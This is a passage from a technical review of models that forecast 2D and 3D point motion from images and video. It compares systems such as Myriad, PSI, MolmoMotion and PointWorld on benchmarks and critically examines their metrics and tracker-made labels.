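The video generators differ from the trajectory model in architecture, size and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of predicting pixels. To isolate it, the researchers kept their own network and changed only what it generated. They shrank the video frames until the pixel codes were about as large as the track codes, and trained every version the same way for the same time. One version generated pixels and tracks together. The researchers discarded its tracks and ran the tracker on its video, as they did for the versions that generated only pixels.

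The table shows the most accurate of three pixel versions, which uses the image autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 3.5. Lower is better throughout.

| Output | Best-of-N, familiar shapes | Best-of-N, new shapes | FVMD per image, familiar / new | LRTL, familiar / new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 147 | 115 | 21,869 / 17,004 | 33.7 / 28.0 |
| Pixels and tracks | 136 | 109 | 20,414 / 16,694 | 28.2 / 24.6 |
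| Tracks | 127 | 129 | 14,950 / 14,748 | 15.9 / 18.4 |

Boduljak and colleagues conclude that generating pixels reduces accuracy because the network must use capacity on lighting and texture. The results for familiar shapes support this on every measure. With new shapes, the version that generates tracks still does better on FVMD and rigidity, but the pixel version has a lower Best-of-N error (115 against 129), even though a tracker had to extract its motion. The version that generates both has the lowest error, 109. The track version's advantage in rigidity is the best-supported finding, although tracker jitter probably widens it. Generating pixels seems to make predicted positions less accurate in some scenes but not in others.

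### Robot scenes and real objects

The researchers also compared their trajectory generator with ATM and Tra-MoE, two regression models that predict a single path for each of 32 points. The test used LIBERO, a simulated environment where a robot arm handles household objects, and all models received a text instruction along with the image. On one set of tasks seen from the side, ATM's squared error was 23.07. The average of eight samples from the generator had an error of 16.70, while a typical single sample had an error of 18.32 and the best of the eight had 10.99. The generator also had a lower error than Tra-MoE on all four task sets and from both camera positions.

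They attribute this lead to modelling uncertainty, but that cannot be the whole explanation. Squared error favours a single best guess over a random draw, as on the ridge, so an otherwise equally good regression model should have beaten the single samples. More of the lead probably comes from richer image features and from predicting the whole scene. To support the importance of predicting the whole scene, they trained versions with grids of 64, 256 and 1,024 points and scored them all on the same 64 points. Best-of-N error fell from 147 with the 64-point grid to 123 with 256 points and 78 with 1,024.

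The results on real objects are mixed. Physics101 is a collection of short videos of objects falling, sliding down ramps, hanging from springs, colliding or dropping into liquid. For each of 1,450 first frames, the researchers drew one forecast from each model and compared it with the tracker's output for the recorded video. The trajectory model had a lower overall squared error than a fine-tuned WAN with 1.3 billion parameters (28.62 against 30.08), but WAN did better on falling objects (16.05 against 19.78) and on liquids (4.48 against 6.00).

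The score of 28.62 belongs to a version without the autoencoder. With the autoencoder, the error was 31.67, slightly worse than WAN's. The researchers suggest that the full model gives more varied forecasts, which a test with one sample and one recorded outcome would penalise. That is plausible, since on Kubric the version without the autoencoder collapsed to a single future for each image. The lead was much clearer on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, where the average of eight samples had an error of 1,476, compared with 2,651 for WAN.

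### Later models, and a score better than the truth

Lu and colleagues dropped the autoencoder and the fixed grid. Their network of about 30 million parameters treats each point as a separate unit and generates positions frame by frame. It reduced the overall error on Physics101 to 21.41, although it did worse than both earlier models on falling objects. *JtT* (Boduljak and colleagues) also dropped the autoencoder, and its network generates each point's frame-to-frame velocity instead of its position. All points on a sliding block then share nearly the same target wherever they start, which makes rigid motion easier to learn. The model also receives the full-resolution colour at each point, which sharpens its forecasts at the edges of objects.

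The table compares these models with the earlier ones on the original 16 scenes. The last row shows how true futures score.

| Forecaster | Best-of-N | FVMD per image | LRTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAN 14B, not fine-tuned | 184.6 | 42,987 | 35.1 |
| Stable Video Diffusion, fine-tuned | 152.2 | 22,799 | 30.1 |
| *What Happens Next?* (2025) | 127.0 | 17,838 | 14.1 |
| Lu and colleagues (2026) | 95.6 | 17,786 | 14.6 |
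| *JtT* (2026), 55 million parameters | 135.9 | 15,695 | 6.8 |
| True futures | 110.9 | 8,845 | 6.7 |

*JtT* almost matches the rigidity of the true motion, but its FVMD is nearly twice that of the true futures. The model has learned more fully how solid shapes move than how often each motion occurs.

The model of Lu and colleagues has a Best-of-N error of 95.6. A perfect forecaster, which would sample from the true distribution, would score about 111, so the model's lower error cannot mean that its forecast is closer to perfect. One likely reason for the lower error is that forecasts near the middle of the possible motions lie closer to a typical outcome than samples from the true distribution do.

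The same problem developed over time in *JtT*'s training runs. *JtT* scored a network of about 200 million parameters every 10,000 training steps. Between steps 50,000 and 130,000, its Best-of-N error improved from 136 to 114 and its rigidity score from 7.7 to 5.3, which is lower than that of real motion. Over the same period, its per-image FVMD worsened from 15,606 to 20,181 as its samples for each image converged on one future. A network with fewer than 10 million parameters did not decline in this way. On FVMD for the whole test set, the larger network was the best of three sizes at 50,000 steps and the worst at 130,000. *What Happens Next?* selected its models by Best-of-N error, so it may have favoured networks that had begun to memorise.

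Part of the remaining error comes from working in the image plane. When the researchers gave the *JtT* network each point's true inverse depth from the simulator, Best-of-N error fell from 120 to 93 on a re-rendered version of the simple scenes and from 94 to 64 on scenes with richer geometry.

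## Forecasts of point motion tested on real video

Simulated scenes leave out most of what people film, such as faces, animals, cloth and traffic. To test forecasts on these, researchers give the model the first image of an everyday video and compare its forecast with what happened next. No one measured how each point really moved, so researchers treat the output of an automatic point tracker as the correct answer. Models also train on this output, and because the tracker needs no human help, almost any video on the internet can become a training example.

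*MotionForesight* (2026), a paper on forecasting 3D motion, cautions that distance from the recorded tracks does not fully measure a forecast's quality, because each clip records only one future. In *JtT*, Boduljak and colleagues inspect forecasts on real clips only by eye, since a model could get the best score by memorising the recorded outcomes. They also rebuilt a forecaster designed for wildlife footage and ran it on the Kubric scenes. It produced more rigid motion than any earlier trajectory generator in their comparison, but its per-image FVMD was the worst, at 26,379. Wildlife clips could not have exposed that weakness, because the metric requires several true futures of the same image.

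### How Myriad builds a forecast

Myriad, the model that Baumann and colleagues introduced in April 2026 together with their 95-clip test set, forecasts the paths of a few points that the user picks in an image. Let xₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ be the position of point i at time step t. The model writes the probability of a whole future as a product:

p(x₁, …, x_T | x₀, I) = ∏ₜ ∏ᵢ p(xₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ | xₜ⁽¹⁾, …, xₜ⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾, all earlier steps, I).

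By the chain rule of probability, such a product can express any joint distribution. To sample a future, the model draws the first point's move for the first step, then the second point's move given the first, and so on through all points before starting the next step. If it has drawn a leftward move for a cup's handle, it can take that into account when drawing the rim's move, so the cup stays in one piece.

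The network is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and it processes a sequence of vectors called tokens. In Myriad, each token represents one point at one step and combines four things: the image features where the point started, which indicate what it belongs to; the features at its current position, which indicate what surrounds it; its latest movement; and a random vector that identifies it. Random vectors with many dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another, so the network can tell the points apart without learning a fixed list of identifiers. In Baumann and colleagues' own test on simulated billiards, the error was 0.00141 with these vectors and 0.00150 without them, a small difference for a component they call critical. A clearer benefit is that a model trained on 16 points can handle 24, which a learned list of 16 identifiers would not allow.

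The transformer encodes information about a point's next move in one vector. A small second network then uses flow matching to turn random numbers into a displacement. It works on two numbers at a time, whereas the trajectory generator in *What Happens Next?* produced all 49,152 numbers of a future together. The range of sizes makes this difficult, since most points barely move from one step to the next and a few move a long way. Excess kurtosis, which measures how often extreme values occur and is zero for a bell curve, is in the hundreds for this data. The researchers therefore give the small network each value at 512 magnifications, with large results capped, so that some copies capture tiny movements in detail and others capture big jumps. On the 95 clips, the error was 0.029 with the magnifications and 0.033 without them. Replacing flow matching with a mixture of bell curves raised the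 error to 0.110.

Myriad has 665 million parameters and was trained for 20 hours on 16 GPUs, using 10 million internet clips with motion labelled by the tracker TAPNext. Each training example covered 16 points over 16 steps. During training, the network always received the tracker's positions for earlier steps, but when forecasting it uses its own predictions. It was therefore never trained to recover from its own errors, which could add up over a long forecast.

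### Small steps or one leap

The same Munich group had earlier tried the opposite approach. *What If* (Baumann, Stracke and colleagues, 2025) presented the Flow Poke Transformer, which predicts in one step where a point will be after a fixed interval. The user can add "pokes", which are known movements at a few places in the image. The model outputs a mixture of bell curves for each point, so its probabilities can be read directly, without drawing samples. In one example, a paw rests on a person's hand. If the paw moves down, the prediction for the hand has a single peak, also downward. If the hand moves down, the prediction for the paw has two peaks, because the paw may follow or stay where it is.

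The Flow Poke Transformer learned from 3.8 million web clips by maximising the log score of the tracked movement. It was tested on talking faces without being trained specifically on faces. Given the true movement of one point, its average error over the rest of the image was 7.64, compared with 9.24 for InstantDrag, a model built for faces. With 100 known points, the errors were 2.51 and 7.29. InstantDrag, though, placed more points within one pixel of the truth when few points were known. The Flow Poke Transformer's predicted spread had a correlation of 0.64 with its actual error, which is evidence that the spread ranks forecasts well by error, but not that it is calibrated. On cartoons, which differ from its training videos, the model tends to drag parts of the background along with the moving object.

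Predicting an object's final position in one leap is hard to learn when objects collide on the way. Suppose a billiard ball 57 mm wide is heading straight for another. If its path shifts sideways by 1 mm, the struck ball leaves at an angle about one degree different, and after a metre it is 17 mm from where it would have been. A second collision at the same distance multiplies the difference by about 17 again. A model that predicts only the final position must learn the combined effect of these collisions at once, whereas in a step of a hundredth of a second most balls continue in a straight line.

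Stepping also has a drawback, because every step can add an error. To find out which effect is larger, Baumann and colleagues trained versions of Myriad with different step sizes and had each forecast half a second of simulated billiards. The average error was 0.0014 with 50 steps, 0.0100 with ten and 0.0282 with one. This is strong evidence for small steps where collisions dominate. However, the comparison covered only billiards, where the training positions were exact, and tracker noise might make very small steps less useful on real video.

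### The OWM benchmark

The test set, OWM, consists of 95 clips from the stock video site Pexels, with 2.5 to 6.5 seconds of motion each. For every clip, the researchers picked a start frame and points on moving objects by hand, tracked the points with TAPNext, and checked the tracks by eye. A recording shows only one of the possible futures, so they chose clips in which the range of possible futures is narrow, as they also explain on the dataset's page, CompVis' *OWM Benchmark*. They favoured jointed bodies and rigid objects and avoided erratic movement. OWM is therefore more predictable than everyday footage, and because the points are already on moving objects, the model does not have to work out what will move.

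OWM also does not test forecasts from a still image alone. Myriad receives the motion of the chosen points over the first two frames, which reveals their velocities, the largest unknown in a photograph. It can also run without this input, and the researchers show some examples in which the paths tend to be simpler, but they report no scores for them.

The comparison includes five video generators, with motion recovered from their output frames using TAPNext. MAGI-1 received earlier frames, while the other four had to infer velocities from a single image. The table shows the three generators that did best on OWM with five samples. The errors are Best-of-N squared distances, so lower is better. Physics-IQ contains filmed experiments, of which only those with solid objects are used here, and Physion contains simulated scenes.

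| Model | Samples per minute | OWM, five samples | OWM, five minutes | Physics-IQ, five samples | Physion, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGI-1 | 0.30 | 0.037 | 0.066 | 0.126 | 0.061 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.14 | 0.039 | did not finish | 0.116 | 0.069 |
| CogVideoX 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.051 | did not finish | 0.100 | 0.063 |
| Myriad | 2,200 | 0.029 | 0.013 | 0.115 | 0.048 |

With five samples each, Myriad leads on OWM with a squared error of 0.029 against 0.037. Squaring enlarges the relative gap, and the corresponding distances are about 0.17 and 0.19. On Physics-IQ, Myriad's error of 0.115 is worse than CogVideoX's 0.100, although CogVideoX had no information about velocity.

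Myriad's lead on OWM may be smaller still. Broken down by scene type, Myriad's errors are 0.031 on rigid motion and 0.039 on non-rigid motion, while MAGI-1's are 0.032 and 0.039. OWM has 30 rigid and 65 non-rigid clips, so the averages should be 0.036 for Myriad and 0.037 for MAGI-1. The same calculation reproduces the overall five-sample scores of all five video generators, but not Myriad's 0.029. Myriad's two sets of figures probably come from different runs. If the breakdown is right, the two models are about equal overall, and they tie on average rank across the scene types. MAGI-1 has clearly lower error on clips without people or animals (0.030 against 0.044), where mechanics matters most. Even a tie would be a good result for Myriad, which has about a seventh of MAGI-1's parameters and produces samples thousands of times faster.

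In the five-minute test, MAGI-1 completes one or two samples and Myriad completes about 11,000. Drawing 2,200 times as many samples reduced Myriad's squared error from 0.029 to 0.013, which reduces the distance error by about a third. Baumann and colleagues plot error against the number of samples and show that the other models gain about as much from additional samples, so Myriad's wide lead after five minutes is due to speed. A faster video generator would narrow that lead. The score also doesn't indicate how a user could recognise the good sample among the roughly 11,000.

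A test on pedestrians, which needs far fewer samples, gave mixed results. The researchers applied Myriad without further training to ETH-UCY, a standard collection of street footage, and compared it with Trajectron++, a specialised model trained on such data. When only the best of 20 samples was scored, Myriad's average error was lower at the site called ETH (0.31 m against 0.39 m) but higher at the other three. At two of those it was more than three times as high, including one where it was 0.53 m against 0.15 m.

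### Planning billiard shots

Drawing thousands of samples makes more sense when the user controls what happens and can choose among the outcomes. Baumann and colleagues tested this with simulated billiards. Each trial starts with a picture of the table and a random goal position for one of the balls. The model forecasts where the balls would go after many possible strikes of the cue ball, which differ in direction and strength. The planner picks the strike with the best expected result, and the simulator plays it. The shot succeeds if the target ball touches the goal position in time. All learned models trained from scratch on data from the same simulator, and all had the same computing budget for the search.

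| Forecaster | Successful shots | Strikes examined per minute |
|---|---|---|
| The true simulator | 84% | 55,162 |
| Myriad | 78% | 496 |
| Myriad, predicting one value per step | 36% | 755 |
| Myriad, with a mixture of bell curves | 24% | 753 |
| Video diffusion, whole clip at once | 16% | 20 |
| Video diffusion, frame by frame | 8–12% | 19–22 |
| Diffusion of whole trajectories | 8% | 161 |
| Flow Poke Transformer | 4% | 13,423 |

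The true simulator still misses 16% of the time because the planner can try only a limited number of strikes. Speed alone doesn't explain the ranking, since the Flow Poke Transformer examined 27 times as many strikes as Myriad and almost never succeeded. The video models were slow and inaccurate, and their success rate doesn't show which problem hurt them more. The closest test of stepping through time is the comparison between Myriad and the diffusion model that generates whole trajectories, which resembles the one in *What Happens Next?*, because both used the same backbone network.

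All the success rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 trials per method. If so, the standard error of Myriad's 78% would be about 6 percentage points. Myriad's gap to the true simulator could then be chance, but its gap to the other learned models is too large for that. The experiment shows that a learned forecaster can be good enough to plan with when it has exact training data, a fixed overhead view and a world that contains only balls, none of which are available in a kitchen.

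### Objects as things that move together

A group at Stanford has built a model that can answer many more kinds of question about a scene. Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model*, divide the world into small local variables, such as the appearance of one image patch now, its appearance a moment later, or its movement in between. Their model, PSI, takes any set X of known variables and a pointer p to an unknown one, and returns a probability for each possible value v:

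Ψ(X, p) = Pr[v | X, p].

PSI is a transformer with 7 billion parameters that learns as a language model does, by predicting the next item in a sequence. Image patches have no natural order as words do, so each sequence alternates between a pointer, which gives a location, and the content found there. Every training example consists of two video frames up to one second apart, the optical flow between them and, where available, the camera's movement. The patches come in random order with a random share of the flow hidden, so the model learns to predict from whatever information is available. The training set contained 3 million clips.

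To sample a future from one image, the user specifies that the camera stays still and selects a patch whose movement is unknown. PSI returns probabilities for that patch's movement. The program draws one value and adds it to the sequence, so the next patch's probabilities depend on that draw. Repeating this patch by patch gives a movement for the entire scene, which PSI can also render as an image. Different random draws and patch orders give different futures. PSI can also predict all patches separately, which is faster but loses the dependence between them.

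Adding up the probabilities of all movements above a certain size gives a map of which parts of a picture are likely to move. These probabilities would be easy to check for calibration, but the researchers present the maps and sampled futures only as examples. They excluded web videos with little movement from the training data, so the model probably overestimates motion in ordinary photographs.

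Venkatesh and colleagues measure whether the right parts move together. They give one point in the image an imagined push and have PSI predict how everything else moves. At each pixel, they take the dot product of the predicted movement and the push, which is large when both go the same way, and average it over eight pushes in different directions. Pixels on the pushed object move with every push and score high. Another object may also move, but in directions unrelated to the push, so its dot products mostly cancel. If someone pushes a person's hand, the arm may move alone or the whole body may follow. PSI samples both outcomes, whereas a model that gives a single answer would blur them.

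On SpelkeBench, a set of images with outlines of movable objects, PSI scored 0.68 out of 1 for how well its regions overlapped the true ones. Segment Anything 2, which learned from human annotations, scored 0.62, and the Flow Poke Transformer scored 0.57. PSI's score fell to 0.59 with one push instead of eight, and a version without optical flow scored 0.58. Finding all the objects without a starting point was harder. PSI's F1 score, which combines missed objects and false alarms, was 0.38, not significantly different from the 0.36 of the earlier method ProMerge.

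PSI also had to find the moving parts of furniture, such as a drawer, in the synthetic images of the Drag-A-Move test. It scored 0.41, while the Flow Poke Transformer scored 0.29 without training on such images and 0.57 after extra training on them. In a third test, PSI moved an object in a photograph by a given 3D shift or rotation, with the help of a separate depth estimator. It scored 0.78 for following the instruction when it used its own outlines of the object and 0.63 when it used those from Segment Anything 2.

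These results are good evidence that PSI has learned which pixels belong together physically. Best-of-N error on a few points hardly tests this. However, the object scores do not depend on how often an object moves or how far it goes, and PSI was trained only on intervals of up to a second.

### Tracker labels and fixed cameras

Errors in the tracker-made labels affect all of these models. According to *Is This Tracker On?* (2025), the usual tests make trackers look better than they are. Videos in one popular real-world set typically have one or two moving objects and few occlusions, and 88% of the tracks in another set are slow or static. Hidden points are a particular problem because a standard tracker gives one position for a point behind an obstacle even when several are possible (*Generative Point Tracking with Flow Matching*, 2025). A forecaster trained on such labels learns a guess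 as if it were a measurement. *Forecasting Motion in the Wild* (2026), which predicts animal movement from a first frame and the animals' earlier motion, avoids this by marking hidden points as unknown.

Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that Myriad inherits the tracker's biases. TAPNext labelled Myriad's training clips, provided the correct answers for OWM and measured the motion in the generated videos. If TAPNext tends to drift in a certain way, Myriad may have learned the same drift and scored better as a result. A video generator, meanwhile, loses points whenever TAPNext loses track of an object in an imperfect frame. The manual check of OWM's tracks limits Myriad's possible advantage but not the penalty to video generators. PSI has a similar weakness because its optical flow labels come from another network, SEA-RAFT.

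The restriction to fixed cameras makes the scores easier to interpret, but cameras on robots and cars move. To learn from moving cameras, Baumann and colleagues also trained a version of Myriad on 3D tracks with the camera's motion removed. Its errors on OWM were 0.036 with five samples and 0.020 after five minutes, both higher than the main model's. The smaller training set may explain the difference, since 3D tracking takes a lot of computation and this version had only 1.5 million training clips. Neither version forecasts the camera's movement.

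## Forecasts of motion in three dimensions

A forecast in the image plane can miss most of a movement. Suppose a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and the rim of a cup is two metres away, 10 cm right of the centre line. If the cup slides 10 cm to the right, the rim moves 50 pixels across the image. If it slides 10 cm towards the camera, the rim moves less than 3 pixels. *TrackCast* (Lin, Weber and Clark, 2026) adds that an object turning out of the image plane can look as if it were changing shape.

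With three coordinates per point, these cases are easy to tell apart. The distance between two points on a rigid object never changes, so we can check whether a forecast bends the cup. With a fixed origin, a parked car has zero displacement even when the camera drives past it. We can also test for collisions, because two balls touch only when the distance between their centres equals the sum of their radii, while balls whose outlines overlap in the picture may be a metre apart.

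Forecasting in 3D makes such errors detectable but does not prevent them. Most 3D forecasters cover only the surface that the camera sees, so collisions at the back of an object go undetected.

### Making 3D labels from ordinary video

Ordinary video records no depth, so researchers estimate it. One model estimates the depth z at each pixel, a second estimates the camera's rotation R and position c in each frame, and a tracker follows a point to its pixel (u, v). The point's position in space is then

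X = R (u · z / f, v · z / f, z) + c.

*MolmoMotion* applied this method to 1.16 million clips, most of which show people handling objects. A vision-language model first finds the object mentioned in the clip's description, and the tracker follows points on it. The program then drops points that do not move coherently with the rest of the object and smooths the depth of the others along the viewing ray. *MolmoMotion* found the resulting tracks more accurate than those from SpatialTrackerV2, which tracks in 3D directly.

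An error in any of the three estimates ends up in the label. In the clips of people handling objects, the median movement is only 7 to 9 cm. At a distance of one metre, a depth estimate that varies by 3% from frame to frame shifts a point by 3 cm, at least a third of that movement. An error of one degree in the camera's rotation shifts a point by 1.7 cm at one metre and by 17 cm at ten. The filter removes much of this noise, but it may also remove real motion, such as that of a crumpling cloth, whose points do not move together.

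Locating hidden points requires guesswork. Lei, Genova and colleagues (2025), in *MoMaps*, found that no 3D tracker could reliably locate a point while something covered it, so they ran an optimisation that fills the gap with a plausible path. Lin and colleagues label the whole surface of an animal, including the side facing away from the camera, but describe the unseen part as only a plausible completion.

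The filters also determine which examples a model trains on. *ObjectForesight* (Soraki, Bharadhwaj and colleagues, 2026) started with 76,885 kitchen clips filmed from the cook's viewpoint and found 229,102 candidate object tracks. It discarded failed reconstructions, blurred or covered views, and objects that nobody moved, which left 59,174 tracks. It then cut these into 2.07 million overlapping windows, about 35 per track. The data therefore favour objects that are easy to see, and they contain far fewer than 2.07 million independent examples.

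### Three-dimensional motion from a single image

Lei and colleagues represent future motion as an image, which they call a Motion Map, or MoMap. For each pixel of the input image, it stores the 3D position of the surface point visible there at each of about 50 steps. The model receives one image, a depth estimate, object outlines and, optionally, a text prompt. Because a MoMap has rows and columns like a photograph, they could retrain the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce it. An autoencoder first shrinks each map about 300-fold, which works because real paths are smooth and neighbouring points move alike. On robot videos, the model's trajectory error was 0.069, compared with 0.176 without the compression and 0.099 when they trained both networks from scratch.

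The training set combined 60,000 clips of robot arms, filmed by fixed cameras, with 3,000 first-person clips of hands and objects. For each test image, MoMap generated ten possible futures, and only the one closest to the true motion was scored, after adjusting for differences in timing. Its error was 0.069 on the robot clips and 0.111 on the hand clips, compared with 0.075 and 0.124 for General Flow, an earlier 3D model that the researchers extended to the same length. These leads are modest and come from a small test set. The regions MoMap predicted would move matched the true ones well on the robot clips (an overlap of 0.81 out of 1) but much less well on the hand clips (0.45).

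PointMotionBench, the 742-clip test that accompanies *MolmoMotion*, compares several forecasters with a baseline that assumes nothing will move. The MolmoMotion model builds on a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model. It receives the image, the 3D starting positions of a few points and a sentence describing the intended action. One version writes future coordinates as text, in millimetres, and another generates them by flow matching. The table gives average errors in metres over up to two seconds for methods that see a single frame, using the best of five attempts. The 3D positions for HOT3D and WorldTrack come from capture systems. The labels for DAVIS, a set of mostly outdoor clips, come from the automatic recipe, and people checked them.

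| Forecast from one frame | HOT3D | WorldTrack | DAVIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing moves | 0.180 | 0.167 | 2.281 |
| Video generator (Wan 2.2, 5 billion parameters), then 3D tracking | 0.200 | 0.852 | 3.074 |
| Track2Act, a 2D track forecaster, with true depth added | 0.294 | 1.230 | 4.853 |
| MolmoMotion, flow matching | 0.183 | 0.165 | 1.380 |
| MolmoMotion, coordinates as text | 0.157 | 0.148 | 1.146 |

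On data whose 3D positions come from capture systems, the better version of MolmoMotion beats a forecast that nothing moves by only 11% to 13%. Even that margin overstates its skill, because it gets five attempts, which don't help a motionless forecast, and a sentence describing what somebody is about to do. The margin on DAVIS is much larger, about 50%, but the motionless forecast is a weaker baseline there because walking people and animals travel farther than objects on a table.

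### Object poses from a short clip

ObjectForesight, the model that Soraki and colleagues trained on the kitchen data, forecasts the motion of one rigid object at a time. It takes the object's recent poses and the 3D shape of the surrounding scene from three frames, then generates the next eight poses with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a sample step by step. The network represents each rotation with six numbers instead of three to avoid sudden jumps in the representation.

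On the kitchen videos, the eight predicted poses cover only about 0.13 seconds. The average position error was 1.6 cm, compared with 2.7 cm for a constant-velocity forecast. Label noise probably explains part of this gap. The constant-velocity forecast was off by 5.3 cm at the last step, and a real object would have to accelerate at about 6 m/s², more than half of free fall, to deviate that far in 0.13 seconds. Jitter of 8 mm per frame in the labels would produce the same error, because extrapolating eight frames ahead from three observed frames multiplies position errors roughly sixfold. A network that had learned to ignore jitter would beat the constant-velocity forecast even if it had learned little about how pans move.

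The HOT3D recordings make a better test, with precise 3D labels and a horizon of 1.33 seconds. After training on them, ObjectForesight had an average error of 2.1 cm, against 13.6 cm for constant velocity. *MolmoMotion* reports a much larger error for ObjectForesight on a different selection of HOT3D clips, 12.9 cm over up to two seconds, against 10.9 cm for MolmoMotion with the same number of frames. At the last step, however, ObjectForesight had the smaller error (19.2 cm against 21.7 cm). The clips, the horizon and possibly the training data differ between the two tests, so the 2.1 cm error may not carry over to other recordings.

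### Turning a tracker into a forecaster

A 3D tracker already represents motion as paths in space, but it needs the whole video as input. *MotionForesight*, by Homanga Bharadhwaj and Yash Jangir, adapts the tracker TrackCraft3R, which itself builds on a video generator, to forecast motion. A learned placeholder replaces each later frame, and the network predicts where the object's points will be at that time. Bharadhwaj and Jangir kept the large pretrained parts fixed and trained a small adapter on 40,000 clips of people handling objects. The model takes 7 frames with estimated depth and forecasts the next 15, without any text input.

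On 150 unseen clips from the same collection, MotionForesight's average error was 4.5 cm, compared with 5.7 cm for MolmoMotion without a description of the action and 11.2 cm for a video generator followed by tracking. On 50 phone videos that the researchers recorded themselves, MotionForesight was only slightly more accurate than MolmoMotion (9.3 cm against 9.5 cm). MotionForesight also had an advantage in the first test because its fixed core is TrackCraft3R, the tracker that produced the correct answers, whereas MolmoMotion learned from a different tracker's labels.

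MotionForesight makes a single forecast and underestimates motion, predicting 72% of the true amount. MolmoMotion overestimates it, at 127%. Predicting the middle of several possible futures would cause underestimation, as in the ridge example, but it cannot be the only cause, because the video generator samples individual futures and moved objects even less (52%). More training data helped MotionForesight, which predicted only 50% of the true motion when trained on 1,000 clips, with an average error of 4.8 cm on unseen clips.

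### Shape changes and hidden surfaces

A forecast of an animal's motion can place the body correctly but get the legs wrong. Lin and colleagues measure the two separately. They shift, turn and rescale each forecast frame to line up with the last observed one, which removes the movement of the whole body, and then measure the error of the parts that bend. Their model, TrackCast, takes 0.6 seconds of reconstructed tracks covering the entire surface and samples the next 2.4 seconds.

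On real animal videos, a forecast that kept the animal's last shape had a bending error of 5.05 voxels, on a grid that divides the cube around the object into 64 steps per side. A single sample from TrackCast did better, at 4.74. PointWorld, which Lin and colleagues adapted from robotics, and a retrained MolmoMotion did worse, at 5.30 and 5.38. Both models predicted too little bending. In their forecasts, only a quarter to a third as many points moved relative to the body as in the videos. They still predicted where the animal would go much better than a forecast of no motion, and PointWorld matched TrackCast on that measure.

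TrackCast represents each path twice, once in the world and once relative to the object's body. Without the body-relative version, its bending error rose to 5.16 on the real videos, and from 3.40 to 6.05 on computer animations, where the labels are exact. This is good evidence that separating deformation from travel helps. But the model handles one object at a time, with no information about its surroundings, so it cannot predict collisions.

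### Separating the camera from the scene

In driving, the camera's own movement causes most of the change in the image. *Future Dynamic 3D Reconstruction* (Morbitzer, Evers and colleagues, 2026) presents FR3D, a model that forecasts the camera's path and the scene's geometry with two networks that exchange information. FR3D predicts the next step from four frames taken by a single camera, then uses its own predictions as input to forecast two seconds or more ahead. The researchers trained it to imitate CUT3R, a model that reconstructs 3D scenes from video. During training, CUT3R received the next frame, and FR3D had to predict CUT3R's internal representation of it from the earlier frames. All the training clips came from one driving dataset, Waymo.

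On KITTI, a driving dataset that FR3D was not trained on, its depth predictions one second ahead were off by 13.2% on average. Repeating the last observed scene gave an error of 16.3%, and CUT3R, which was given the future frames, had an error of 8.7%. FR3D thus closed about 40% of the gap between the two. Two seconds ahead, it closed only about 12%, with an error of 17.8% against 19.0% for repeating the last scene and 8.6% for CUT3R. When FR3D's two networks worked without exchanging information, the error in the camera's position after one second on Waymo more than doubled, from 0.223 to 0.489.

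These depth scores don't reflect one weakness, because the evaluation first rescales and shifts each predicted frame to fit the true depth. In scenes with a stationary camera, the predicted depth of stationary surfaces should stay constant, but it changed by 6.7% between 0.2 and 1.0 seconds ahead. Rescaling reduced the change to 1.6%, so most of the error comes from drift in the overall scale. A car's planner needs the distance to a wall in metres and has no true depth to rescale against. FR3D also tends to forecast cross traffic as moving partly along the road, probably because most vehicles in its training data travel in that direction.

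FR3D outputs the most likely camera path and one matching scene. If the driver might turn either way at a junction, the model predicts only one turn. Reconstruction models like CUT3R commonly assign a confidence value to each observed pixel, but Morbitzer and colleagues leave predicting the range of possible futures to later work.

### Forecasts that depend on a robot's plan

*PointWorld* (Huang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) takes as input a robot's intended movement and a cloud of scene points from one or a few depth images. The movement is given as 3D points on the gripper's surface, with a position for each step. In a single pass of about 0.1 seconds, the model forecasts the displacement of every scene point over ten steps of 0.1 seconds. Because the gripper appears only as moving points, the same model can learn from robots with different arms and hands. The training data contain about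 2 million trajectories, or 500 hours, from real and simulated robots.

The scene points have positions but no velocities, so a ball rolling towards the edge of a table and a ball at rest produce the same input. In effect, the model treats the scene as motionless until the robot acts. That suits a robot working alone at a table, where nothing else moves, but the objects' mass and friction are still unknown.

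To choose an action, a planner samples many gripper paths, forecasts the outcome of each, and scores each path by the squared distance between the forecast positions of selected scene points and their targets. It then averages the paths, giving exponentially more weight to the better ones, and repeats the process. A person or a vision-language model selects the points and targets. With a single trained model and one depth image per task, a real robot arm pushed rigid objects, handled soft and jointed ones, and used tools, without demonstrations or further training. These results are direct evidence that 3D forecasts are useful for control, but weaker evidence that the forecasts are accurate, because the planner only needs them to rank the candidate actions correctly.

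PointWorld also outputs a confidence value for each point and step. Leaving out a weight that emphasises moving points, the training loss for one point is

½ (ρ(e) · exp(−s) + s),

where e is the error of the forecast position, ρ is a penalty that grows with the error, and s is the network's own estimate of uncertainty. For a given point the loss is smallest when exp(s) equals the expected penalty, so the network does best by reporting how wrong it is likely to be. Huang and colleagues added s to stop the network from fitting unreliable labels, and then noticed that it was also high along the edge of a cloth falling from the gripper. The value therefore mixes tracker noise with real unpredictability. A single number per point also cannot express that a ball will roll either left or right.

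### Running a physics engine on a photograph

Another approach predicts motion with the laws of physics instead of a learned forecaster. *PhysGen3D* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) turns a single photograph into a simulation. Pretrained networks outline the objects, build a complete 3D model of each, estimate the depth of the background, and place the objects in it. The language model GPT-4o then estimates each object's density, elasticity and typical real-world size, and the friction of the surface under it. A physics engine that represents objects as particles computes the motion, treating the background as a fixed obstacle.

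This approach needs no training on motion. Collisions happen in three dimensions, and a user can turn a rigid toy into a soft one. In a user study, Chen and colleagues found that PhysGen3D had more realistic physics than the commercial video generators Pika, Kling and Gen-3 and matched users' intentions better, with comparable image quality. Those generators are now old, and viewers judged whether the motion was plausible, not whether it matched a recorded motion.

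The user also has to supply each object's starting velocity, which the photograph doesn't show. PhysGen3D therefore computes what would happen after a given push but doesn't estimate which pushes are likely. The simulated motion also depends on its estimates of materials and size. If it estimates that an object and the table it falls from are twice their real height, the simulated fall lasts 1.4 times as long as the real one.

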